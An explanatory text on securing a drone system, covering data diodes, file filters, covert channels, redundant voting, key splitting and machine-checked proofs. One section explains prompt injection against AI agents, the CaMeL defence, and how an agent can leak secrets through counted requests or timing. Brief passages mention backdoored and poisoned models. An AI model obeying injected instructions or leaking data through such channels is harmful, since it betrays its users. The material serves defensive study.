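NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic to read later, and changing algorithms does not protect messages they have already recorded. Equipment that checks signatures in fixed hardware may also be hard to change. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists this among NSA's priorities for new purchases. The drone's builder should therefore choose a flight controller whose signature check can be updated, or one that already uses a post-quantum signature.

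### Links that cannot carry a reply

Some boundaries need to carry data in only one direction. A data diode is a link built so that nothing can travel back. In a common design, a single optical fibre connects a circuit board that has a light source to one that has a light sensor. The receiving board has no light source, so no software fault or stolen password can create a return path. An inspector can check this by looking at the hardware, which is much easier than checking a firewall's rules and code.

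A diode's direction depends on what the owner wants to protect. A secret network can take in weather data or software through a diode without letting secrets out. A power station can send its readings out through a diode without letting commands in. In the drone, the flight controller could report speed and position to the commercial processor this way. A hacked processor could read the reports but not attack the flight controller through that link.

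Ordinary internet connections do not work over a data diode, because the receiver cannot send back the confirmations that the sender uses to identify and resend missing data. Engineers put a small computer on each side to imitate the machine at the far end. The sender's confirmations come from the computer on its own side, so they do not show whether the file reached the receiver.

The link therefore has to guard against losses in advance. Suppose a one-gigabyte file travels as a million packets and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost. The chance that all of them arrive is

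(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

If the sender transmits every packet twice and losses are independent, both copies of a packet are lost one time in 10¹², and about one file in a million arrives incomplete. But losses often come in bursts, for example when the receiving computer is briefly too busy to keep up. Designers therefore send the second copy later or spread repair data across many packets.

A diode that admits data to a secret network also admits malware. The malware can't send anything back, but it may not need to. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It could spread by USB drive to computers without an internet connection, and it already contained the instructions it needed. A diode also protects only its own link. If a maintenance worker connects one laptop to both sides, data can get back out through the laptop.

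### Filters that rebuild files

A picture from the drone may have to move from an ordinary network to a secret one. The main danger is that a malicious file can exploit a mistake in the software that opens it, because modern file formats are complicated. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, analysed an attack on iPhones by the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. The attackers sent a PDF disguised as a GIF. It exploited a flaw in the code that reads an old image-compression format, then used more than 70,000 of that format's drawing commands to simulate a small computer in the phone's memory.

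Scanning for known malicious files would have missed this one, which was new. A safer method is to rebuild every file:

1. A converter on the outside opens the file and writes its content in a very simple format. It does the dangerous work, so the design assumes that an attacker may take it over.
2. A diode carries the rebuilt file across.
3. A checker tests whether the file obeys the simple format's rules exactly, and discards it if not.
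4. Software on the inside opens the approved file or converts it to something more convenient.

The NCSC's guidance on importing data safely recommends a similar sequence. For a colour picture 640 pixels wide and 480 high, the simple format can be a plain list of brightness values, three per pixel and one byte each. The checker confirms that the picture has the declared size and exactly

640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 bytes.

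Every possible byte in the converted image is a valid brightness, so a malicious converter can produce only a strange picture, with no commands or hidden structure to confuse the program that reads it. The checker is small enough to verify, and some makers build it in hardware. It must not share code with the converter, because one malicious file might then defeat both.

Conversion loses whatever the simple format cannot express. A spreadsheet arrives as numbers without its formulas, and users who need the formulas will look for ways around the filter. Conversion does not check whether the content is true, so a doctored photograph of an empty road passes through. A painted mark on a vehicle that triggers a backdoor in the vision model also survives, because the converter preserves what the picture shows.

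Moving files out of a secret network is harder. Malware on the inside could hide 921,600 bits in a picture, enough for 3,600 encryption keys of 256 bits, by changing the lowest bit of each brightness value. People cannot see the difference. The filter can replace those lowest bits with random ones, but the malware can use the next bits up. Organisations therefore often allow out only short messages with fixed fields, or require a person to approve each release. Even a fixed field can hide data, because a vehicle's position given to the nearest centimetre has several digits that nobody will check.

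### AI agents that read untrusted text

An AI agent on the ground station has the same problem with text. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection, which means writing instructions into a document to try to make the agent follow them. The American tests of DeepSeek's models measured this kind of hijacking. Training makes a model less likely to obey such instructions but does not guarantee that it will ignore them.

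Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, instead put the protection outside the model, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, extends an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Suppose an operator asks the agent to send today's mission summary to the liaison officer whose address is in the meeting notes. The system handles the request in these steps:

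1. A planning model reads only the operator's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address, finds the summary and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address, a second model reads the notes and has to return a value in the form of an email address. This model has no tools, so it cannot send or change anything. The planning model does not see the notes or the address.
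4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against written policies. One policy might say that a document may go only to people who already have permission to read it. If the action breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the operator.

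An attacker who edits the notes to say "send everything to this address" cannot add a step, because the program already exists when the second model reads them. The attacker can still replace the liaison officer's address with another. Dividing the models does not prevent that, so the labels are needed too. The interpreter uses them to determine that the address came from the notes and that its owner may not read the summary, and it blocks the email.

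The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attempted prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an unprotected system completed 84%, a difference of about seven tasks. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL, so the score depends on the implementation. The gap with the unprotected system could be larger on work that suits the design less well. For instance, if the operator asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the planning model cannot write the program without reading the email. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, which makes it slower and more expensive.

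The guarantees do not cover attacks that change only what the agent tells its user, which the researchers did not try to stop. If a document tells the second model to report that a road is clear, the operator may receive a false summary even though the agent has taken no forbidden action. The guarantees also depend on policies that somebody has to write. Loose policies let harmful actions through, while strict ones require the operator's approval so often that the operator may start approving everything.

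The interpreter and policies belong to the trusted computing base, and the researchers did not prove the interpreter's code correct, as seL4's developers did for their kernel. The planning model needs less trust than it would in an ordinary agent, but it still needs some. If its weights contain a backdoor that the operator's own words trigger, it may write a harmful program, and the policies will catch only the harmful actions they were written to forbid.

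Information can also escape through an agent's pattern of actions. Suppose the program reads a private number between 0 and 255 and downloads a harmless public picture that many times. The requests contain nothing secret, but whoever runs the picture's server can learn the number by counting them. An error that stops the program early can also reveal one bit, because the server's operator can see that the next request never came. CaMeL has a stricter setting that labels everything inside a loop with the source of the number that controls the loop. This blocks the counting trick but interrupts more legitimate tasks, and information can still leak through timing.

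### Leaking a key one bit at a time

Counted downloads, altered pixels and packet timing can all serve as covert channels, like the shared cache through which the drone's camera software could pass on its position. A very slow channel can be enough if the secret is short. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes

256 bits ÷ 1 bit per second = 256 seconds,

or 4 minutes and 16 seconds. The table gives times for other speeds and secrets.

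| Speed of the channel | 64-bit position | 256-bit key | One-megabyte picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | under 1 second | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | 64 seconds | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 93 days |
| 1 bit per 10 seconds | 11 minutes | 43 minutes | 2.5 years |
| 1 bit per hour | 2.7 days | 11 days | 913 years |

The Pentagon's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* treated covert channels above 100 bits per second as fast and considered those below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. The lower threshold is sensible for documents and pictures, but not for encryption keys. A key for DES, the standard American cipher of the time, had only 56 bits and could have leaked in about a minute through a channel near that limit.

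Designers usually narrow a channel by adding noise, such as random delays. Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability p. The most that can get through reliably, per bit sent, is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 11%, C is about a half, so the key takes at least eight and a half minutes instead of four. If 40% of the bits arrive wrong, C falls to about 0.03, and the key still gets out in around two and a half hours. C reaches zero only at p = 50%, when what the receiver sees is unrelated to what the sender did. At any lower p, the sender can overcome the noise by repeating the message.

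To close a channel completely, a designer has to make everything the receiver can observe independent of the secret. For network traffic, that means sending packets of one size at a fixed rate, with dummy packets when there is nothing to send. This wastes capacity and adds delay. The same idea matters for devices that rival states must both trust. The designer also has to know every way in which one part can affect what another part sees, including heat, power use and error messages, and nobody has a complete list of these. For example, an agent that can choose which second of a given hour to send an email has 3,600 options, so its choice can convey almost 12 bits. At one email a day, it could leak a 256-bit key in about 22 days. To prevent this, another part of the system has to decide when the email goes out.

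It is often easier to protect the key than to close the channel. If a device replaces its 256-bit key every minute, a channel of one bit per second reveals at most 60 bits of each key, leaving 196 that nobody can guess. This works only if the untrusted part cannot reach the longer-lasting secret from which the device makes new keys. The drone's builder can go further and keep the radio key in a small separate chip, which encrypts whatever it receives and never reveals the key. The camera software then has no key to leak, but it can still leak the coordinates of whatever its pictures show, which fit in 64 bits.

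## Combining parts from different suppliers

NSA requires two encryption layers to come from independent makers, and the same approach works for parts that calculate something or keep a secret. A drone builder could install three flight computers from three companies, so that a hostile company would have to defeat at least two of them. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the parts fail together.

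### The arithmetic of voting

Von Neumann's majority vote passes on the answer that at least two of three parts give. Suppose each part fails with probability p on any one use, and the failures are independent. The system fails if exactly two parts fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.001 it comes to 0.000002998, or about three failures in a million uses, against 1,000 for a single part.

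A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts at once for one shared reason, such as a power surge or a bug in code that all of them use. Suppose one in ten of each part's failures is of this kind. The shared cause then strikes with probability 0.0001, each part fails independently with probability 0.0009, and the system fails with probability of about

0.0001 + 3(0.0009)² − 2(0.0009)³ ≈ 0.000102.

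| Arrangement | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| One part | 1,000 |
| Two out of three, all failures independent | 3 |
| Two out of three, one failure in ten shared | 102 |
| Three out of five, one failure in ten shared | 100 |

The shared cause now accounts for about 98% of the system's failures. Adding two more parts would prevent almost none of them, but halving the share of part failures that have a common cause would nearly halve the total. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and a designer rarely knows the real one.

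When components report numbers, the voter can take the middle value, because honest sensors seldom agree exactly. If two honest altimeters read 100 and 102 metres and a malicious one reads 5,000, the middle value is 102. The result stays between the two honest readings whatever the malicious altimeter reports.

### Counting suppliers instead of parts

Sabotage by a supplier is a common cause that can affect every part the supplier sells. Let q be the chance that a supplier is hostile. If all three flight computers come from one supplier, the chance that it can take over the vote is q, and buying thirty computers from that supplier would not lower it. If the three computers come from different suppliers whose hostility is independent, the chance that at least two are hostile and can together take over the vote is 3q² − 2q³. If q is 1%, the chance of a takeover is 1% with one supplier and about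 0.03% with three.

The builder has to count the parties that could control parts of the system, counting each party once even if it controls several parts. Suppose a drone has five computers that decide by majority vote, and three of them come from one company. That company controls the vote, even though the builder has three suppliers. Capping each supplier's share, as some governments do for telecoms networks, limits this kind of control.

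Parts from different brands can also share a source, since two companies may send their designs to the same foundry or buy the same ready-made block. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with access to a chip's layout files could swap cells in them, and the normal production line would then copy the change into the chips. If a system takes a vote among its chips, adding more of these would only add compromised votes.

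### When a liar gives different answers

The simple vote relies on a trusted voter that sees every answer. Some systems have no such voter, so their members have to agree among themselves. A malicious member can then send different messages to different members. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this situation using generals around a besieged city who have to agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

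Three components cannot reliably agree if one of them may send false messages. Suppose a drone's navigation unit sends two flight computers a command to either climb or hold. Each computer controls half of the motors, so they must act alike. The computers can compare the commands they received.

1. In one case, the navigation unit is honest and tells both to climb. Computer 2 is malicious and tells computer 1 that it heard "hold". Computer 1 should obey the honest unit and climb.
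2. In another case, the navigation unit is malicious. It tells computer 1 to climb and computer 2 to hold. Computer 2 honestly reports that it heard "hold".

Computer 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so it must climb in both. By the same reasoning, computer 2 must always obey the order it received directly, so in the second case it holds. The two honest computers then do opposite things.

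A fourth member solves the problem. The navigation unit sends its order to three computers, each computer passes the order it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If one computer passes on a false order, the other two still each have two reports of the true order. If the navigation unit sends false or conflicting orders, all three computers relay them accurately and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same choice, though it may be wrong.

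A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f hostile ones. The proof shows that a group of 3f members could withstand f hostile ones only if three members could withstand one, because each of the three could simulate f members. Likewise, thirty computers, ten from each of three suppliers, are no better than three computers if one supplier is hostile, since withstanding ten hostile computers requires 31 in total. Forty computers, ten from each of four suppliers, would be enough.

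These results assume that members can misreport what others said. If members sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the group can tolerate any number of members that send false messages. Computer 2 could not invent an order to hold, and if the navigation unit signed two contradictory orders, the computers could show them to each other and fall back on a rule agreed in advance. All members then depend on the signatures, and the flaws announced in December 2026 may affect some of the signature algorithms.

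### The Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 is the standard engineering example of redundancy with different parts. Its pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which command the control surfaces. The design has three of every hardware resource, including computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths (Yeh, 1998, *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*).

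Three primary flight computers calculate the commands. Each has three processing lanes, with processors from Intel, AMD and Motorola, so a flaw in one maker's processor affects only one lane in each computer. According to Military Embedded Systems, each flight computer also transmits on its own channel, so a faulty computer cannot block the others by flooding a shared line.

Four other units, called actuator control electronics, link the flight computers to the control surfaces. FlightGlobal describes them as mainly analogue, whereas the flight computers are digital. If all three flight computers fail, the pilots can still fly the aircraft through these units.

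The programs in all nine lanes come from the same source code, which different compilers translate for the different processors. This protects against a faulty or corrupted compiler, but a mistake in the source code would affect every lane. Other aircraft vary the software as well. The Space Shuttle had four computers with identical software and a fifth with a different program, and the Airbus A320 uses five computers that run four different software packages.

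### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming means writing several programs for the same task and voting on their results. It should protect against programming mistakes if different teams make different ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each separately wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

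Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. Several programmers checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same error. They noted that redundant hardware parts can also fail together, citing an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts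 of a triply redundant system.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its classroom process was too casual, with too few acceptance tests and no common development standards, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA experiment in which six teams' programs had 82 faults before acceptance, with only one pair of identical faults.

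In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied to their critics that the programs in their experiment failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independence. A later NASA experiment, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also found dependent failures.

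The critics' better objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a three-program system as failed whenever two programs failed on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. In that case, a voter would find no majority and could raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Which of them is right depends on the property the designer needs. Withholding a command when there is no majority protects integrity, because no wrong command goes out, but it reduces availability. For example, a train signal can turn red when the programs disagree, but a drone in flight still needs a command.

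In the experiment, voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 700 inputs in a million to about 40, an improvement of about 18 times. The published figures imply that the rate would have been only about one in a million if the programs had failed independently, so a designer who assumed independence would have expected an improvement of several hundred times. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that the most critical systems need.

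### AI models from different companies

AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had the same geometrical error, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

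Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one very unreliable program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Without that program, the average before voting would have been about 173, so voting helped much less among the programs a careful builder would have kept.

The broadest evidence on shared mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The study compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two large public collections, looking at the questions both models got wrong.

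| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A system that compares two models and raises an alarm when they disagree would miss 60% of their joint errors on the first collection. Some of this overlap has a harmless cause, since tempting wrong options attract people as well as models. But pairs shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design, so how developers build their models also matters. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

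Different companies' models resemble each other partly because the companies use the same materials. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists overlapping public training text, models derived from a common base or trained on another model's output, and shared test suites. Sabotage can also spread through these materials. If 250 poisoned web pages can install a backdoor in one model, they may install it in the models of every company that collects them, and those models would then fail together when the trigger appears.

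Later studies of different tasks show the same pattern:

- **Law:** in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions. Weaker members probably pulled the vote down too, so correlated errors may not explain the whole gap.
- **Programming:** Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 problems. Three-program votes achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% if all three programs came from one model.
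- **General knowledge and reasoning:** Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models. They measured how different two models' writing was by checking how much a compression program saved by compressing their texts together. The pairs that differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance.

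Choosing models by how differently they behave in tests may therefore work better than choosing them by company. These studies cover language models, so the drone's builder would have to measure how often candidate vision models miss the same vehicles. Testing with ordinary pictures would reveal shared weaknesses but not a shared backdoor.

### Splitting a key among rival makers

Voting protects integrity but makes it harder to keep a secret. If three chips each hold a copy of the drone's radio key, any one of them can leak it. The solution is to give each chip only a share of the key. Suppose the key is 43 and the shares are 37, 85 and 21, which add up to 143. The last two digits of the sum are the key. Someone who knows only 37 and 85 learns nothing about the key, because each possible third share gives a different key and all 100 keys remain equally likely. Real keys are far longer but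 can be split in the same way.

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a device called Myst on this principle. Its chips create and use a key without ever putting the shares together:

1. Each chip picks a random share xᵢ and calculates a matching public value from it. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from that value to the share.
2. Each chip sends the others a fingerprint of its public value before anyone reveals the value itself. Otherwise a malicious chip could wait for the others and choose its own value so that the combined key was one it knew.
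3. The chips reveal their values, check them against the fingerprints and add them up. The sum is the public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message.
4. To decrypt, each chip multiplies part of the encrypted message, C₁, by its own share and returns the result. The computer that asked for the decryption subtracts all the results from the other part, C₂.

With three chips, the last step is

message = C₂ − x₁C₁ − x₂C₁ − x₃C₁ = C₂ − xC₁,

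where x is the complete private key, which never exists in any one place.

The prototype is a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, with each chip in a group from a different manufacturer. Decryption took 119 milliseconds and signing 517, less than 1% longer than with one chip, because the chips work at the same time. The signing time excludes a preparatory step of about 169 milliseconds that the device can do in advance. Creating a key took about 300 milliseconds longer than with one chip. Together, the 40 groups performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. That is fast enough to set up the drone's radio link at take-off but far too slow to encrypt video, so an ordinary chip would still handle the temporary key for the video.

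A single malicious maker can still block the device, because it needs all three shares. Designers can instead choose a scheme in which any k of t chips suffice. An attacker then needs k chips to steal the secret, or must disable t − k + 1 to block the device. These numbers add up to t + 1, so for a fixed t, raising k makes theft harder and blocking easier.

| Chips needed to use the key | Makers needed to steal it | Makers needed to block it |
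|---|---|---|
| One of three (each has a full copy) | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three, as in Myst | 3 | 1 |

Using 40 groups helps if individual chips wear out, but not if a hostile maker with chips in every group makes them stop working. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this risk because a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks secrets.

### When suppliers work together

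Myst protects the key even if every chip is malicious, as long as at least one maker's chips do not share their parts of the key with the rest. But splitting the key gives no protection against an intelligence service that has infiltrated all three makers.

Rival companies have commercial reasons not to conspire, but they may share an owner, a foundry or a government that can compel them. Mavroudis and colleagues list NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung, Infineon and Athena as possible sources of chips. NXP, STMicroelectronics and Infineon all have their headquarters in Europe, so a buyer worried about cooperation between European governments would want at least one chip from elsewhere.

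*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the threat of a hardware trojan from 0 to 10 when companies in a single chip's supply chain collude. The rating is 10 if the designer, the company that integrates the design and the manufacturer all collude, 8 if only the designer and integrator do, and 6 if only the integrator and manufacturer do. The designer adds more to the threat than the manufacturer because a designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a trigger that tests will almost never hit.

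The ratings rank threats by judgement and do not measure risk. They may understate what a manufacturer can do alone. The white paper assumes that a manufacturer must add circuitry, which makes a trojan easier to find, but the swapped cells that Dorschel and colleagues studied need no extra circuitry.

Myst's security depends on whether makers of competing chips collude, which the white paper does not cover. Its approach of examining each stage is still useful, because a problem at a stage that several makers share can compromise all their chips even if the makers don't collude. Myst's chips all run software from one developer, whom the design trusts, and the prototype uses the elliptic curve P-256. If Valsorda is right about the flaws announced in December 2026, an attacker may be able to work out the private key from the public one without corrupting any of the chips. The designers say that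 switching to another curve is easy, but chips already in service would need new software and new keys.

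## Checking the output instead of the producer

Voting and key splitting protect a system only while enough suppliers stay independent. For some tasks a builder can use a single supplier without relying on its honesty, because a correct answer is much easier to check than to find. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 2,773 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 47 by 59 and confirm the result. A checker is a small trusted part that tests an untrusted part's output in this way and discards whatever fails. It has to satisfy one rule:

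*if the checker accepts y as an answer to problem x, then y is a correct answer to x.*

The rule must hold for every possible y, including one from a producer who knows exactly how the checker works.

The drone's ground station could use an untrusted AI agent to search for a route and a short trusted program to check it. The program adds up the distances, compares the total with the battery's range and confirms that no leg crosses a forbidden area. It checks only these conditions, so a hostile agent could still pick the most exposed of the acceptable routes.

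### Freivalds' test

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The usual method needs n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a product. Given A, B and a claimed product C, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares

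A(Br) with Cr.

If C is correct, the two always match. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
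| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The test catches any wrong product at least half the time. If C has an error in column j, switching the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of that error. The gap therefore cannot be zero both times. After 20 rounds with fresh random columns, the chance of missing an error is at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1 in 1,048,576.

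Each round takes about 3n² multiplications. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 1 billion, against 69 billion for recomputing the product. Below 60 rows, 20 rounds take more multiplications than recomputing it. If the checker draws the entries of r from 2³² whole numbers instead of two, a single round misses an error with a probability of at most 1 in 4.3 billion.

The test assumes that the producer commits to C before learning r. A producer who knows that r will be (1, 1) can raise one entry of C by 1 and lower its neighbour in the same row by 1, and the errors cancel. So the source of random numbers belongs to the trusted computing base, and a chip with a weakened generator, like the one that Becker and colleagues designed, could undermine the test.

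### Programs that carry a proof

Necula and Lee (1996) applied the same division of labour to software in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wanted an operating system kernel to run code from a stranger at full speed. Their method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

1. The kernel's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read one area of memory and write to another.
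2. The supplier sends the program along with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel works out from the machine code which statement has to be true for the program to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement.
4. If the check succeeds, the program runs without further supervision.

The kernel doesn't need a signature or any knowledge of who wrote the program. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof sent with it is no longer valid and the kernel rejects the program, or the proof is still valid and the altered program is still safe.

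Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters that relied on run-time checks. But the programs were tiny, and they said that producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty. The seL4 kernel's developers later needed about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so it is now practical to require them.

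### Mathematics that only a machine can check

Mathematicians now use this method for proofs too long for anyone to read. They write the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's) checks every step against fixed rules of logic. In late summer 2026, Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the agents wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the finished proof uses 29,500. Anthropic reports that people wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true has to understand that line and trust the kernel, but doesn't have to read the proof.

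OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows the difference between checked and unchecked work. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

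Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, found that only one of 30 manuscripts near his field had a Lean proof. Checking the rest by eye is slow. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have released the checked results first.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Independent mathematicians ran several different checkers on it, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of them had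 unnoticed bugs.

Bugs in the trusted parts of a proof checker are worth looking for. In September 2026 a security company published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how it exploited a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result, so the company could combine the two answers into a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

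The kernel was not at fault. Accepting compiled code adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, and Lean shows this in the list of assumptions it prints for a theorem on request, so a careful reader would have spotted the extra entry. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. However, the company came across the bug while using an AI model to review code, and an AI that writes proofs could look for such bugs too.

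Using several checkers is a sensible defence, and the non-profit Lean FRO lists two tools from 2026 that support it. One compares independent checkers, and the other re-checks an exported proof in a sandbox. But independently written programs can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with 27 programs written by students. All the Lean checkers also implement the same logical rules, so none of them would catch an error in the rules.

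### A correct proof of something else

A proof checker cannot check whether the statement proved is the one people care about. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One estimate in OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different argument.

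A simpler case shows how this can happen. The three researchers gave a chatbot a false argument for a true theorem about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The argument factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked the chatbot to translate the argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the factors corrected. Lean accepted the proof, although the original argument was wrong.

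None of this casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks that the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But anyone who builds on an intermediate step in the paper cannot assume that Lean checked it.

A checked theorem can also differ from what its announcement claims. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the checked theorem establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. Checking the proof again cannot settle this dispute, which is about what the theorem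 means.

### Accepting software on its proof

AI can now prove properties of programs in addition to mathematical theorems. The company Logical Intelligence (2026) reported in May that its agent had solved 94% of VeriSoftBench, a set of proof tasks from real software projects, compared with 69% for the next best system. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers gave whole theorems to Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool, and it outperformed systems designed for proving, so special training is not essential.

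The largest of the 2026 examples concerns xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a team that ran many AI agents in parallel to produce a proof of 1.6 million lines, eight times as long as seL4's first proof. The team did not have to read most of it. Even the agents' descriptions of what each function does need little trust, because if two of them conflict, the proof of the top-level theorem fails. People have to judge only that theorem and the hardware model it relies on.

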